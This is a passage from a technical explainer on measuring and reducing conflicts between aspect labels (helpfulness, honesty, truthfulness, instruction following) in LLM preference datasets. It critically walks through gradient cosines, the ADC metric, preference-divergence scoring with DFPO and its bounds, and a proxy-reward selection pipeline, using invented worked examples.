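Zhang and colleagues pair the best-rated response with a random other one. This tends to give larger quality differences, and therefore fewer conflicts, than pairing two random responses. Pairing the two best responses would give more conflicts. The number of conflicts can therefore change with the pairing method even if the judge and the responses stay the same.

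The table also shows that the rate rises with the number of aspects, so a rate for four aspects isn't comparable with a rate for two. Calculating a separate rate for each combination of aspects avoids this problem and shows which aspects conflict. In the five invented pairs, the honesty and helpfulness labels conflict on two of the three pairs where neither is tied, while the instruction following and truthfulness labels never conflict.

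Counting needs several labels per pair, and it misses conflict that acts through similar pairs.

### Comparing gradients

Gradients capture some of that interaction. For each aspect, a developer averages the DPO gradient over a sample of pairs, then compares the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Kim and Lee did this for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, using 128 pairs for each of the four UltraFeedback aspects. They computed the gradients at the starting model and, to save memory, only in the attention layers. The gradients guide their training method, which trains a separate add-on for each aspect and merges the add-ons. Computing the gradients and merging the add-ons took about 0.3 GPU-hours in total.

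The six pairwise cosines between the four gradients were all positive, ranging from +0.39 for helpfulness and instruction following to +0.61 for helpfulness and honesty, with a mean of +0.51. But for about 71% of the parameters, at least one of the four gradients had a different sign from the others.

These results are compatible because large coordinates dominate the cosine, while a sign count weights all coordinates equally. For example, the gradients (3, 1, −1) and (3, −1, 1) have opposite signs on two of three coordinates, but their cosine is 7/11, or about 0.64, because they agree on the large one.

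The 71% is also higher than the average rate of conflict between two aspects, because a coordinate counts as conflicting even if only one of the four gradients differs in sign. Three of the six pairs of aspects have opposite signs when one gradient differs from the other three, and four pairs do when the gradients split two against two. On average, two aspects therefore have opposite signs on 36% to 47% of the coordinates, compared with 50% if the signs were random.

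Some sign disagreement is therefore normal even for well-aligned gradients. If the coordinates followed a normal distribution around zero with a correlation of 0.5 between any two aspects, 60% of them would have mixed signs across four aspects. The measured 71% is somewhat higher, perhaps because many small coordinates have nearly random signs.

Because all six cosines are positive, a small enough step along the sum of the gradients improves all four aspects at once, at least for these parameters and samples. Kim and Lee say their figures don't show that improving one aspect must hurt another.

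The result is too favourable to serve as an audit of UltraFeedback, though. Kim and Lee kept only pairs whose winner was also the overall winner, and assigned each pair to the aspect that favoured the winner most. This removed the explicit conflicts before they computed any gradient, because no label in their sample could contradict the overall label. An audit should use random pairs and each aspect's own labels.

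If two aspects label the same random pairs, the cosine is closely related to the count. Suppose they disagree on a share $c$ of the pairs, and the gradients of different pairs have equal length and are perpendicular to each other. Pairs with agreement then add to the similarity and pairs with conflict subtract from it, which gives

$$\cos = 1 - 2c$$

If the pairs' gradients were equal in size and did not overlap, disagreement on 30% of the pairs would give a cosine of 0.4. Comparing gradients gives information beyond the count of disagreements only because real gradients overlap, for instance when many pairs favour the longer answer.

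Sampling noise pulls the cosine towards zero, so even two samples of 128 pairs from the same aspect would have a cosine below 1. That same-aspect cosine is the right baseline for +0.51, but Kim and Lee don't report it. They also measured the cosine only at the start of training, before any margin had changed.

### Predicting one aspect's labels from another's

When each pair has a label for only one aspect, reward models can substitute for the missing labels. The developer holds back some pairs from each aspect, trains a small reward model per aspect on the rest, and tests every model on every aspect's held-back pairs. A model's accuracy on its own aspect shows how consistent that aspect's labels are, and its accuracy on another aspect shows how much the two aspects agree.

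Zhang and colleagues train such reward models anyway, because they need them to compute preference divergence. Selecting UltraFeedback pairs by preference divergence and training on them took 18.6 GPU-hours, compared with 10.1 for an equally large random subset, so the reward models and scoring took about 8.5. For the smaller HelpSteer data, the difference was 3.7 GPU-hours. They checked the models' predictions only against labels for the same aspect, so the extent of conflict between aspects has to be judged from the cross-aspect results.

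A rough conversion is possible. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on its own aspect, $o$ its accuracy on another aspect's labels, and $c$ the share of pairs on which the two aspects truly disagree. The model matches the other aspect's label if it is right and the aspects agree, or if it is wrong and they disagree:

$$o = a(1-c) + (1-a)c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{a-o}{2a-1}$$

If a model is 80% accurate on its own aspect and 62% accurate on the other ($o$), the estimated conflict rate is 0.18/0.60, or 30%. This assumes that the model is equally accurate on both sets of pairs and that its mistakes are independent of the conflicts. The estimate is also more sensitive to errors in $o$ when the model is less accurate on its own aspect. A one-point error shifts the estimate by less than two points at 80% accuracy, but by five points at 60%.

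A value of $o$ below 50% means that the aspects disagree on most pairs, as Bai and colleagues found for helpfulness and harmlessness. Values between 50% and $a$ are harder to interpret. If the two aspects have different kinds of prompts, as in HH-RLHF, the model's predictions may be near random because the material is unfamiliar, and the formula would count the resulting errors as conflict.

Length bias can make measured conflict too low. Reward models tend to favour longer responses, so models for different aspects can agree on a pair just because one response is longer. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred response is longer and pairs where it is shorter makes this bias visible.

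### Alignment Dimension Conflict

The most expensive measure tests directly whether training for one aspect damages the others. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, call it Alignment Dimension Conflict, or ADC. They first train a reward model on all $n$ aspects and record its accuracy $u_s$ on each aspect $s$. They then make $n$ copies, train each copy further on a single aspect $i$, and record the new accuracies $\bar u_{i,s}$. Only falls on the other aspects count:

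$$\mathrm{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq i}\big(\min\{\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\ 0\}\big)^2$$

Wu and colleagues describe ADC as the second moment of the summed drops in accuracy, but the formula squares each drop before adding. If extra training on helpfulness lowers harmlessness accuracy by 10%, and extra training on harmlessness lowers helpfulness accuracy by 5%, ADC is (100 + 25)/2, or 62.5.

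The reward models were based on Llama 2 7B and trained for 1,000 steps on all aspects, then for 4,000 more on a single aspect. The test set had 1,000 pairs per aspect. Each single-aspect run took about six hours on four A100 GPUs, so these runs took about 96 GPU-hours for four aspects and 144 for six, excluding the initial training on all aspects.

The results below include ADC-B, a variant of ADC that measures the falls on the skill categories of RewardBench, a public test for reward models. The square root of ADC gives a typical fall in percent.

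| Dataset | Aspects | ADC | Square root of ADC | ADC-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 85.04 | 9.2 | 204.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.23 | 8.2 | 126.3 |
| Hummer | 6 | 14.35 | 3.8 | 38.7 |
| Hummer-F | 6 | 12.92 | 3.6 | 36.0 |

Hummer is a version of UltraFeedback that Wu and colleagues built to score low on conflict. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 400 random pairs and name the quality that made one better, which produced 37 names. GPT-4 then merged these into six aspects with as little overlap as possible: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Next, GPT-4 scored both responses in every pair on each aspect, and Wu and colleagues assigned each pair to the aspect with the largest gap between the two scores. An earlier attempt to have GPT-4 pick the aspect from a list failed because it tended to pick the aspects at the top. For 11.2% of the pairs, two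 or more aspects had almost the same gap. Hummer assigns these pairs at random among the tied aspects, while Hummer-F leaves them out, along with pairs whose gap is below 0.5.

The new aspects may not be the main reason for the low score. Before assigning any pairs, Wu and colleagues discarded those whose summed UltraFeedback scores differed by less than 4, which cut the data from 100,000 pairs to 46,000. In the five invented pairs, the same filter keeps only pairs 2 and 5, which removes both conflicts without changing the aspects. A fair comparison would apply the filter to UltraFeedback with its original four aspects, but they report no such run.

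Wu and colleagues put the improvement in ADC at 8 to 10 times, but their values give factors between 4.7 and 8.8. Because ADC squares the falls, the typical fall is only two to three times smaller. The highest factors come from runs that also changed the training by sampling more pairs from aspects with below-average accuracy. On the same data, this change lowered ADC from 14.35 to 11.04 for Hummer and from 12.92 to 9.62 for Hummer-F, so ADC partly reflects how the developer trains the reward model.

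Averaging can also hide severe conflicts. If two aspects each lower the other's accuracy by 20%, a dataset with only those two has an ADC of 400. Adding four aspects that conflict with none of the others lowers the ADC to 27, though the original conflict is as bad as before. The individual drops in accuracy are therefore more informative than their average.

Random error always raises ADC, because gains in accuracy don't offset losses. If the true changes were all zero and each measured change had a random error of 2%, ADC would still be about 2. Extra training on one aspect can also lower accuracy on others through forgetting rather than conflict. Training another copy of the model for just as long on a mix of all aspects would show how much of the drop comes from forgetting.

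To show that ADC matters in practice, Wu and colleagues measured how often the reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to provoke harm. Each did so about 46% of the time at first. Extra training on the worst single aspect raised the rate by 6.2 percentage points for HH-RLHF, 8.5 for UltraFeedback and 3.8 for Hummer. Hummer's rate rose least, as its ADC predicts, but the other two are in the reverse of the predicted order, and three datasets are too few to establish a link.

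### Relabel, select or leave the data alone

None of these measures has an established threshold above which a dataset needs treatment, but the pattern of results can narrow the choice.

If two ratings of the same aspect disagree almost as often as ratings of different aspects, the labels are too noisy to measure conflict well, and relabelling comes first. A reward model's low accuracy on its own aspect also suggests noisy labels, although the aspect may just be hard to learn. A stricter rating guide or a better judge can reduce the noise. If every response already has ratings on all aspects, their mean can replace a label based on one aspect without any new ratings.

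Training on a selected subset makes sense if the labels within each aspect are consistent, labels for different aspects often conflict on similar prompts, and the developer wants a single model from ordinary DPO. The developer can rank the pairs by preference divergence or keep only those whose labels agree across all aspects. A developer who can train a separate output for each aspect has less reason to discard pairs.

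The data can stay as they are if labels for different aspects disagree about as often as repeated ratings of the same aspect do, or if most conflicts occur on prompts that make clear which aspect should decide, such as requests for help with a crime.

An audit can't show which response is better when the aspects disagree, so it helps to have people check some of the conflicting pairs. A random sample of 200 pairs is enough to estimate the share of labelling errors to within about seven percentage points.

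## Preference divergence, a conflict score for each pair

An audit describes a whole dataset, but a developer who wants to train on part of it needs a score for every pair. One option is to count the aspects that oppose the label, but a count treats a slight difference like a large one. Zhang and colleagues account for the size of each difference with a score called preference divergence (PD), which is minus the sum of the reward gaps on all aspects except the one that supplied the label. PD is negative if the other aspects on balance agree with the label, and positive if they oppose it. The score first appears as a term in a training loss, direct fine-grained preference optimization (DFPO).

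### From the average reward to a loss

The derivation follows the one for DPO, with the average of the aspect rewards in place of a single reward. With $\kappa$ aspects, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{k} r_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

As before, the best model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

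$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa\beta}\sum_k r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Taking logarithms gives an expression for the sum of all the rewards. But each label in the data reflects only one aspect, $k$, so the next step isolates the reward for that aspect and moves the others to the right-hand side:

$$r_k(x,y) = \kappa\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa\beta\log Z(x) - \sum_{k'\neq k} r_{k'}(x,y)$$

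As in DPO, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term becomes $\kappa$ times the margin $M_\theta$, and the last becomes the PD:

$$\mathrm{PD} = -\sum_{k'\neq k}\big(r_{k'}(x,y_w) - r_{k'}(x,y_l)\big)$$

The DFPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\kappa M_\theta + \mathrm{PD})$ over the pairs from all aspects. With a single aspect there are no other rewards, so PD is 0 and the loss is the DPO loss. Several lines of the derivation in Zhang and colleagues' appendix leave out the exponential, but the final loss is correct.

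A more general version of this loss is two years older. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derived MODPO, one of the methods that Shen and colleagues later compared with pooled DPO. It gives each aspect a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. If $\Delta r_{k'}$ is the reward gap on aspect $k'$, the loss on a pair with a label for aspect $k$ is

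$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[M_\theta - \sum_{k'\neq k} w_{k'}\,\Delta r_{k'}\Big]\Big)$$

Setting every weight to $1/\kappa$ turns this into the DFPO loss. Zhou and colleagues use the general form on pairs labeled for one aspect, with reward models for the others, and train a separate model for each choice of weights. Zhang and colleagues apply the DFPO loss to a pool of pairs with labels from different aspects, then use the extra term to select data.

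### Two pairs with four aspects

In two invented pairs with four aspects each, the aspect that supplied the label has a reward gap of +0.5. The other three aspects agree with the label on the first pair and mostly disagree with it on the second.

| | Agreed pair | Disputed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on the labelled aspect | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Gaps on the other three aspects | +0.8, +0.6, +0.5 | −0.7, −0.4, +0.1 |
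| PD | −1.9 | +1.0 |
| Gradient weight at a margin of 0, DFPO | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Gradient weight at a margin of 0, DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ideal margin | +0.6 | −0.125 |

The gradient weight in DFPO is $\sigma(-\kappa M_\theta - \mathrm{PD})$. At the start of training it is $\sigma(1.9)$ for the agreed pair and $\sigma(-1.0)$ for the disputed pair, so the agreed pair has about three times as much influence on the first step. In plain DPO the two pairs start with the same weight.

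The ideal margin is the margin under the best model for the average reward. From the formula for that model, it equals the average of the reward gaps:

$$M^* = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_k \Delta r_k = \frac{\Delta r_k - \mathrm{PD}}{\kappa}$$

In the last expression, $k$ is the labelled aspect. The average is 2.4/4, or +0.6, for the agreed pair and −0.5/4, or −0.125, for the disputed pair. The best model would therefore favour the loser of the disputed pair slightly more than the reference model does. Plain DPO raises the margin on both pairs, so it trains the disputed pair in the wrong direction.

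Plain DPO and DFPO would also settle at different margins if a judge labelled each pair many times on the same aspect. With a gap of 0.5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the winner 62% of the labels. Plain DPO would settle at a margin of 0.5 on both pairs, which is close to the ideal for the agreed pair but far from it for the disputed one. DFPO would settle at the ideal margin on each.

With only one label per pair, however, DFPO doesn't lower the margin on the disputed pair either. Its gradient weight is always positive, so it still pushes the margin up, only less strongly than DPO does. Lowering the margin requires other labels for the same pair or for similar ones. Suppose all four aspects label the disputed pair, each according to the sign of its own gap. Two labels then favour each response, and plain DPO leaves the margin at 0. DFPO also uses the sizes of the gaps. It gives the two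 labels for the original winner weights of 0.27 and 0.35, and the two against it weights of 0.45 and 0.52, so the margin falls, as it should.

### Reading the score

PD depends on the label as well as the pair of responses. If the rating differences in the laptop example serve as reward gaps, a helpfulness label makes answer B the winner, and PD is +3 because A is rated one point higher on each of the other three aspects. A truthfulness label makes A the winner, and PD is 0 because A is rated one point higher on both instruction following and honesty, while B is rated two points higher on helpfulness.

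The ideal margin doesn't depend on which aspect supplied the label. Both labels give a margin of 0.25 in favour of A. This follows from the derivation, since the label supplies the missing part of the average in one case and the reward models supply it in the other. Zhou and colleagues found some experimental support for this. They trained models on BeaverTails with helpfulness labels and a harmlessness reward term, and also with the two aspects swapped. Neither arrangement was clearly better.

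Because PD is a sum, not a count of how many aspects disagree, one strong disagreement can outweigh two weak agreements. A positive PD therefore doesn't always mean a conflict with the majority of the other aspects, although Zhang and colleagues interpret it that way. If B were three points more helpful instead of two, the truthfulness label would have a PD of +1 even though two of the other three aspects agree with it.

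PD also leaves out the gap on the labelled aspect. If the label is right about its own aspect, a negative PD means that the label agrees with the average reward, but a positive PD doesn't always mean that it disagrees, because the ideal margin is negative only if PD is larger than the labelled aspect's gap. If that gap were 2 instead of 0.5 on the disputed pair, PD would still be +1.0, but the ideal margin would be +0.25 and the label would agree with the average reward. Ranking pairs by the average gap on all aspects would identify such cases, and takes little extra work once every aspect has a reward model.

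The sum also assumes that one unit of reward means the same on every aspect. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the winner. An aspect on which judges agree 90% of the time has a gap of 2.2, and one on which they agree 60% of the time has a gap of 0.4, so aspects with consistent labels dominate the sum. To make the aspects comparable, Zhang and colleagues rescale the estimated gaps to a range from −1 to 1. The rescaled gaps are no longer log-odds, so they can be used to rank pairs but not to calculate the exact ideal margin.

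### The selection problem

A developer could train with the DFPO loss directly. In Zhou and colleagues' code, the general version takes only two more lines than DPO. But both versions need reward models for the aspects without a label, and errors in those models directly affect the training signal. Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss can depend entirely on these models. With random labels, it still leads to the best model for the given rewards, because all the information then comes from the reward gaps.

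Zhang and colleagues give that risk as one reason to use PD to select pairs instead. An error in the score then matters only if it moves a pair across the cut-off. Their other reason is that under DFPO, low-value pairs still take up computing time and influence the model, even when their weight is low.

They define the selection problem in two levels. The developer may keep a share $\lambda$ of the dataset $D$, called the selection budget. For each possible subset $S$ of that size, training with plain DPO on $S$ produces a model. The best subset is the one whose model has the lowest DFPO loss on all of $D$, including the pairs it never saw:

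$$\min_{S\subset D,\ |S|=\lambda|D|}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFPO}}(\pi_S, D) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi_S = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, S)$$

The definition assumes every PD is known, although in practice reward models have to estimate it. Even with known PDs, trying every subset would be infeasible. For the UltraFeedback pairs and a budget of 30%, the number of possible subsets has more than 16,000 digits, and each subset would need its own training run. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for bounds on the loss that they can calculate without training.

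### The two theorems

The first theorem describes the trained model by a few constants. Let $R$ be the pairs left out. After training on $S$, every margin on $S$ lies between $c_1$ and $c_2$, the average margin on $R$ is at most $c_0$, and the average of $-\log\sigma(\kappa M)$ on $R$ is at most $\ell$. The DFPO loss on the full dataset then has the lower bound

$$-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\kappa c_2 + \mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{PD}]\big) - (1-\lambda)\log\sigma\big(\kappa c_0 + \mathbb{E}_R[\mathrm{PD}]\big)$$

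and the upper bound

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\log\sigma(\kappa c_1 + \mathrm{PD})\big] + (1-\lambda)\big(\ell - \mathbb{E}_R[\log\sigma(\mathrm{PD})]\big)$$

The lower bound uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average input. The upper bound replaces the loss on each left-out pair with a larger sum of two terms, one for the pair's margin and one for its PD.

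The second theorem concerns the choice of $S$. If all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $\mathbf{r}$, and

$$\frac{2(\kappa-1)}{\kappa}\,\mathbf{r} \le c_2 - c_0,$$

then selecting the pairs with the most negative PD minimises both bounds at once.

Pairs with a very negative PD start with the highest DFPO loss. All the aspects favour the winner, so the ideal margin is large, but the actual margin is 0 at the start of training, and the loss measures this shortfall. Training raises the margin on the pairs in the subset, and a given rise reduces the loss most where the shortfall is greatest. The table shows the effect of raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 with four aspects.

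| PD | Loss at a margin of 0 | Loss at a margin of 0.5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | 2.04 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| +1.0 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

Suppose the dataset contains only the agreed pair and the disputed pair, and only one of them can be used for training. The average loss before training is 1.18. If training gives the chosen pair a margin of 0.5 and leaves the other at 0, the average loss falls to 0.48 with the agreed pair and to 1.04 with the disputed one.

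The proof for the upper bound repeats this comparison. If a selected pair has a higher PD than a left-out pair, swapping the two lowers the bound, so the developer can keep swapping until the subset consists of the pairs with the most negative PD. The lower bound depends only on the average PD of each group. The selected group has an advantage of $\kappa(c_2 - c_0)$ from its larger margins, and because the loss is convex, the bound is lowest when the difference in average PD exactly offsets that advantage. The theorem's condition ensures that the most extreme selection can't go past that point, so selecting pairs with more negative PD always lowers the bound.

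### What the theorems leave open

The theorem shows that selecting pairs by PD minimises the bounds on the DFPO loss. Because real margins vary from pair to pair, the subset with the lowest bounds may not have the lowest loss. Selecting by PD would minimise the loss itself if every selected pair gained the same margin and every left-out pair stayed at 0.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the chosen pair ends with a margin between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other stays at 0, so that $\ell$ is 0.69. The theorem then puts the average loss in these ranges:

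| Available pairs | Chosen pair | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD −1.9 and +1.0 | −1.9 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| PD −1.9 and +1.0 | +1.0 | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| PD −0.5 and +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| PD −0.5 and +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The ranges don't overlap for the first two pairs, so the agreed pair is certainly the better choice. They overlap for the other two, so the bounds alone can't show which choice is better. Part of the ranges' width comes from the upper bound, which overstates the loss on each left-out pair by 0.69 if its margin stays at 0.

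The published abstract accurately describes the result as "loss-bound optimality". The abstract of the first version, *Beyond Single*, described it as a proof that the strategy is optimal, which is more than the theorems establish. The experiments don't establish optimality either. Zhang and colleagues compare the trained models by judged win rates rather than DFPO loss, so the experiments test the selection rule but not the explanation for it.

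The theorem's swapping argument also relies on an unstated condition that $c_1$ is positive, which means that every selected pair must end with a positive margin. A 30% budget on UltraFeedback selects about 19,000 pairs, and a single negative margin among them breaks the condition. If $c_1$ is negative, the argument gives the opposite result, and the upper bound favours the most positive PD values. One such pair would hardly change the trained model, so this is a weakness of the bound more than of the selection rule.

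The stated condition, by contrast, is easy to meet. With four aspects and rewards between 0 and 1, $c_2$ must exceed $c_0$ by 1.5, while no ideal margin can be larger than 1. Since $c_2$ only has to be at least as large as every selected margin, the developer can always assume a higher value. But a higher $c_2$ brings the selected pairs' part of the lower bound closer to zero, which makes it less informative about the actual loss.

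The theorem's most serious weakness is that it holds the constants fixed while the subset changes. They actually depend on which pairs the developer selects, because training on one pair also moves the margins of similar pairs. PD has no term for this redundancy, so selecting by PD can fill the budget with near-copies of one pair. Suppose a dataset has three near-copies of one pair, each with a PD of −1.9, and one unrelated pair with a PD of −1.0. The budget allows two pairs, and training on any pair gives it and its copies a margin of 0.5. Selecting by PD takes two of the copies and leaves the unrelated pair untrained, for an average loss of 0.81. Selecting one copy and the unrelated pair lowers the average loss to 0.56.

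The dependence can also favour PD selection. If the subset contains opposite labels on similar pairs, they limit each other's margins, and both $c_1$ and $c_2$ fall. A subset of agreed pairs has less of this interference, so its margins can grow further. The theorem doesn't model this effect, which is probably the main practical reason to remove conflict.

The same omission limits what the theorems imply about the size of the subset. They compare only subsets of equal size, never a subset with the full data. With the constants held fixed and $c_1$ positive, both bounds are lowest when the developer keeps every pair, because each added pair gains some margin and a higher margin always lowers the recorded loss. So the theorems give no reason to expect training on 30% of the pairs to work better than training on all of them.

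The recorded label is part of the reason. Raising the margin on the disputed pair from 0 to 0.5 lowers its DFPO loss by 0.3, although the ideal margin is negative. If the loss is averaged over the labels that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for that aspect, the same change raises it from 0.69 to 1.18. On the agreed pair, the change lowers the averaged loss from 1.32 to 0.68. By this measure, training on the disputed pair is harmful, so leaving it out is an improvement whatever the budget. This is a stronger argument for discarding such pairs than the theorem provides, but it supports a cut-off based on the ideal margin, not a fixed percentage.

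### Equal weights

In all these results, the objective is the average of the aspect rewards, with every aspect weighted equally. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is an assumption and suggest other objectives for future work, including a weighted average and the reward on the worst-scoring aspect.

The choice can change which response should be preferred. On the disputed pair, if the labelled aspect has a weight of $w$ and the other three share the rest equally, the ideal margin is positive when $w$ exceeds 0.4. A developer who cares most about that aspect should therefore keep a pair that equal-weight PD would discard. In the laptop example, A has the higher average rating, but its worst rating is 3 and B's is 4, so B is better under the worst-aspect objective.

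With equal weights, the sum also depends on how the developer divides quality into aspects. Splitting truthfulness into factual accuracy and absence of invented detail would count it twice, even if what users want stayed the same.

Pairs at the negative end of the ranking are less affected by this problem. With four aspects and reward gaps of at most 1, a PD below −2 requires all three other aspects to agree with the label. The winner is then better on every aspect, so any set of positive weights gives the same direction. A subset selected with a small budget may consist mostly of such pairs, while a larger one also includes pairs whose selection depends on the weights.

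### The sign in the proofs

Anyone who implements the method from the appendix should check the sign, because the proofs reverse it. In the main text, $\Delta\phi_k$ is the PD, and the loss contains $\kappa M + \Delta\phi_k$. The proofs use $\kappa M - \Delta\phi$, without the subscript, where $\Delta\phi$ is minus the PD. The first version includes a note about this change before the proofs. Selecting the largest $\Delta\phi$, as the proofs prescribe, gives the same pairs as selecting the lowest PD, as in the main text. But selecting the largest values of the main text's $\Delta\phi_k$ gives the pairs with the most conflict. Zhang and colleagues tested that selection as a control, and it produced a model worse than the one they started from. The agreed pair can be used to check an implementation: its PD should be −1.9, and it should rank ahead of the disputed pair.

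The proof of the lower bound also drops $c_0$, which is valid only if the average margin on the left-out pairs is zero or negative. Restoring the term gives the condition stated in the theorem, so the conclusion still holds.

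## Selecting the subset step by step

The PD of a pair depends on reward gaps that nobody has measured, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the gaps with proxy reward models, which are small and used only to score the data. They then train the larger model with ordinary DPO on the pairs they keep. The settings below are the ones they used with UltraFeedback.

| Step | Setting |
|---|---|
| 1. Divide the pairs into disjoint sets, one per aspect | one randomly drawn aspect per pair |
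| 2. Train a proxy reward model for each aspect | Llama-3.2-3B with a system prompt per aspect, on 30% of the pairs |
| 3. Counter length bias | balanced sampling, and a length penalty of 0.001 |
| 4. Score every pair with the other aspects' proxies | three reward gaps per pair |
| 5. Scale the gaps and add them up | divide by the 0.98 quantile, clip to the range −1 to 1, sum, reverse the sign |
| 6. Keep the pairs with the most negative PD | 30% of the pairs in the main experiments |
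| 7. Train with DPO | one pass over the subset |

### Dividing the pairs and training the proxies

If the four UltraFeedback aspects have equal shares, each set in step 1 contains about 15,900 pairs, of which about 4,800 train the proxy. The division should be random because each proxy later scores pairs from all the other sets. Otherwise, a proxy may have to score material unlike anything in its training, as happens with HH-RLHF. For example, the helpfulness set might contain only coding questions and the honesty set only medical ones.

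For step 2, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's small open model, first to follow instructions and then as a reward model, for one epoch with the Bradley-Terry loss. They later used DPO to align a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. The single reward model served as the proxy for all four aspects, with a different system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, for each. The honesty prompt describes an assistant that admits what it doesn't know and never invents personal experiences, while the truthfulness prompt describes one that gives only verifiable information.

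A shared network is convenient, but unlike separate proxies, it might ignore the system prompt and learn a single general preference. The scores for all aspects would then agree, and PD couldn't detect conflicts between them. A developer can test for this by scoring some pairs under every prompt and checking whether the score gaps are almost identical across prompts.

The other risk is leakage. A shared network was trained on 30% of the pairs and their labels, so it may score the recorded winner higher under every prompt. PD would then be too negative for those pairs, and too many of them would end up in the subset. Separate proxies avoid this because only the proxies for the other aspects score each pair, and none of them was trained on it.

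A larger proxy is more accurate but takes more computing time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small model is enough, because a single aspect is easier to learn than overall quality. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, an 8B proxy would take about 23 GPU-hours instead of about 8.5, which would use up nearly all the time saved by training on 30% of the pairs.

Proxy accuracy matters more for finding good pairs than for keeping out the worst ones. When all three other aspects favour the winner, proxies that are each 90% accurate will all be correct on 73% of pairs. This falls to 51% at 80% accuracy and 34% at 70%. But when all three aspects favour the loser, even proxies with 70% accuracy will all be wrong on less than 3% of pairs. These figures assume that the proxies' errors are independent, which is doubtful if they all favour longer responses.

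### Correcting for length

Zhang and colleagues correct for length in two places. The first is the choice of training pairs. Let $f^+$ be the share of an aspect's pairs in which the winner is at least as long as the loser, and $f^-$ the share in which it is shorter. The target share of pairs with longer winners in the proxy's training data is

$$\hat f^+ = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau}+e^{f^-/\tau}}$$

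If 70% of the winners are longer and the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the target is 60%. A higher temperature brings the target closer to 50%, but at $\tau = 0.2$ it is 88%, more lopsided than the original data. As a rule of thumb, $\tau$ should be above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues don't report the value they used.

The targets have to be shares of the whole training sample. The published algorithm can also be read as using them as sampling weights, 0.6 for each pair with a longer winner and 0.4 for every other pair. In this example, that would produce a training set in which 78% of the winners are longer.

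The second correction is a penalty in the reward model. It treats the proxy's reward as the sum of a quality part and a length part, where the length part is a constant $\rho$ times the length of the response. Subtracting the length part leaves the estimated quality gap:

$$g = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \rho\,\big(\mathrm{len}(y_w)-\mathrm{len}(y_l)\big)$$

Training minimises $-\log\sigma(g)$, and step 4 uses $g$ as the reward gap. With $\rho = 0.001$ and length counted in tokens, a winner that is 300 tokens longer than the loser incurs a penalty of 0.3.

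Because $g$ is used in both places, a flexible proxy can, with enough training, learn to add $\rho$ times the length to its own reward. This cancels the penalty, and $g$ becomes the gap that an ordinary reward model would give. The penalty therefore works only if training stops before the proxy has fully adapted. At the start, the proxy's own gap is close to 0, so $g$ is about −0.3 for the pair above, which favors the shorter response. One epoch on a few thousand pairs may not completely cancel the penalty. A developer who wants a more dependable correction could train the proxy with the ordinary loss and subtract the penalty only when scoring.

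To test the two corrections together, Zhang and colleagues removed both and repeated the selection at a 30% budget. They evaluated the trained Llama models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. Without the corrections, this rate was about 3 percentage points lower at all three conflict levels (22.9% instead of 26.1% at the lowest level). The unadjusted win rate fell by less than 2 points, and the answers became 3% to 11% longer. Some length bias therefore passes from the proxies through the selected pairs to the final model.

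### From reward gaps to a subset

In step 4, a pair with a truthfulness label gets reward gaps from the proxies for instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, but not from the truthfulness proxy. With two responses per pair and three proxies scoring each response, the 63,452 UltraFeedback pairs require about 381,000 reward scores.

The five invented pairs below show the gaps before the length correction. The length difference is the winner's length minus the loser's, in tokens.

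| Pair | Aspect of the label | Length difference | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | truthfulness | +100 | +1.3 | – | +0.7 | +2.1 |
| 2 | instruction following | +800 | – | +1.0 | +0.8 | +3.6 |
| 3 | honesty | −200 | +0.6 | +1.0 | – | +1.4 |
| 4 | truthfulness | 0 | −0.4 | – | −0.2 | +6.0 |
| 5 | helpfulness | +400 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 | – |

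The helpfulness gaps are much larger than the honesty gaps, which may only mean that the helpfulness proxy gives more extreme scores. To put the aspects on the same scale, step 5 divides each gap by $q_k$, the 0.98 quantile of the absolute gaps for aspect $k$. By definition, 98% of the gaps are no larger than $q_k$. Any result beyond −1 or 1 becomes −1 or 1:

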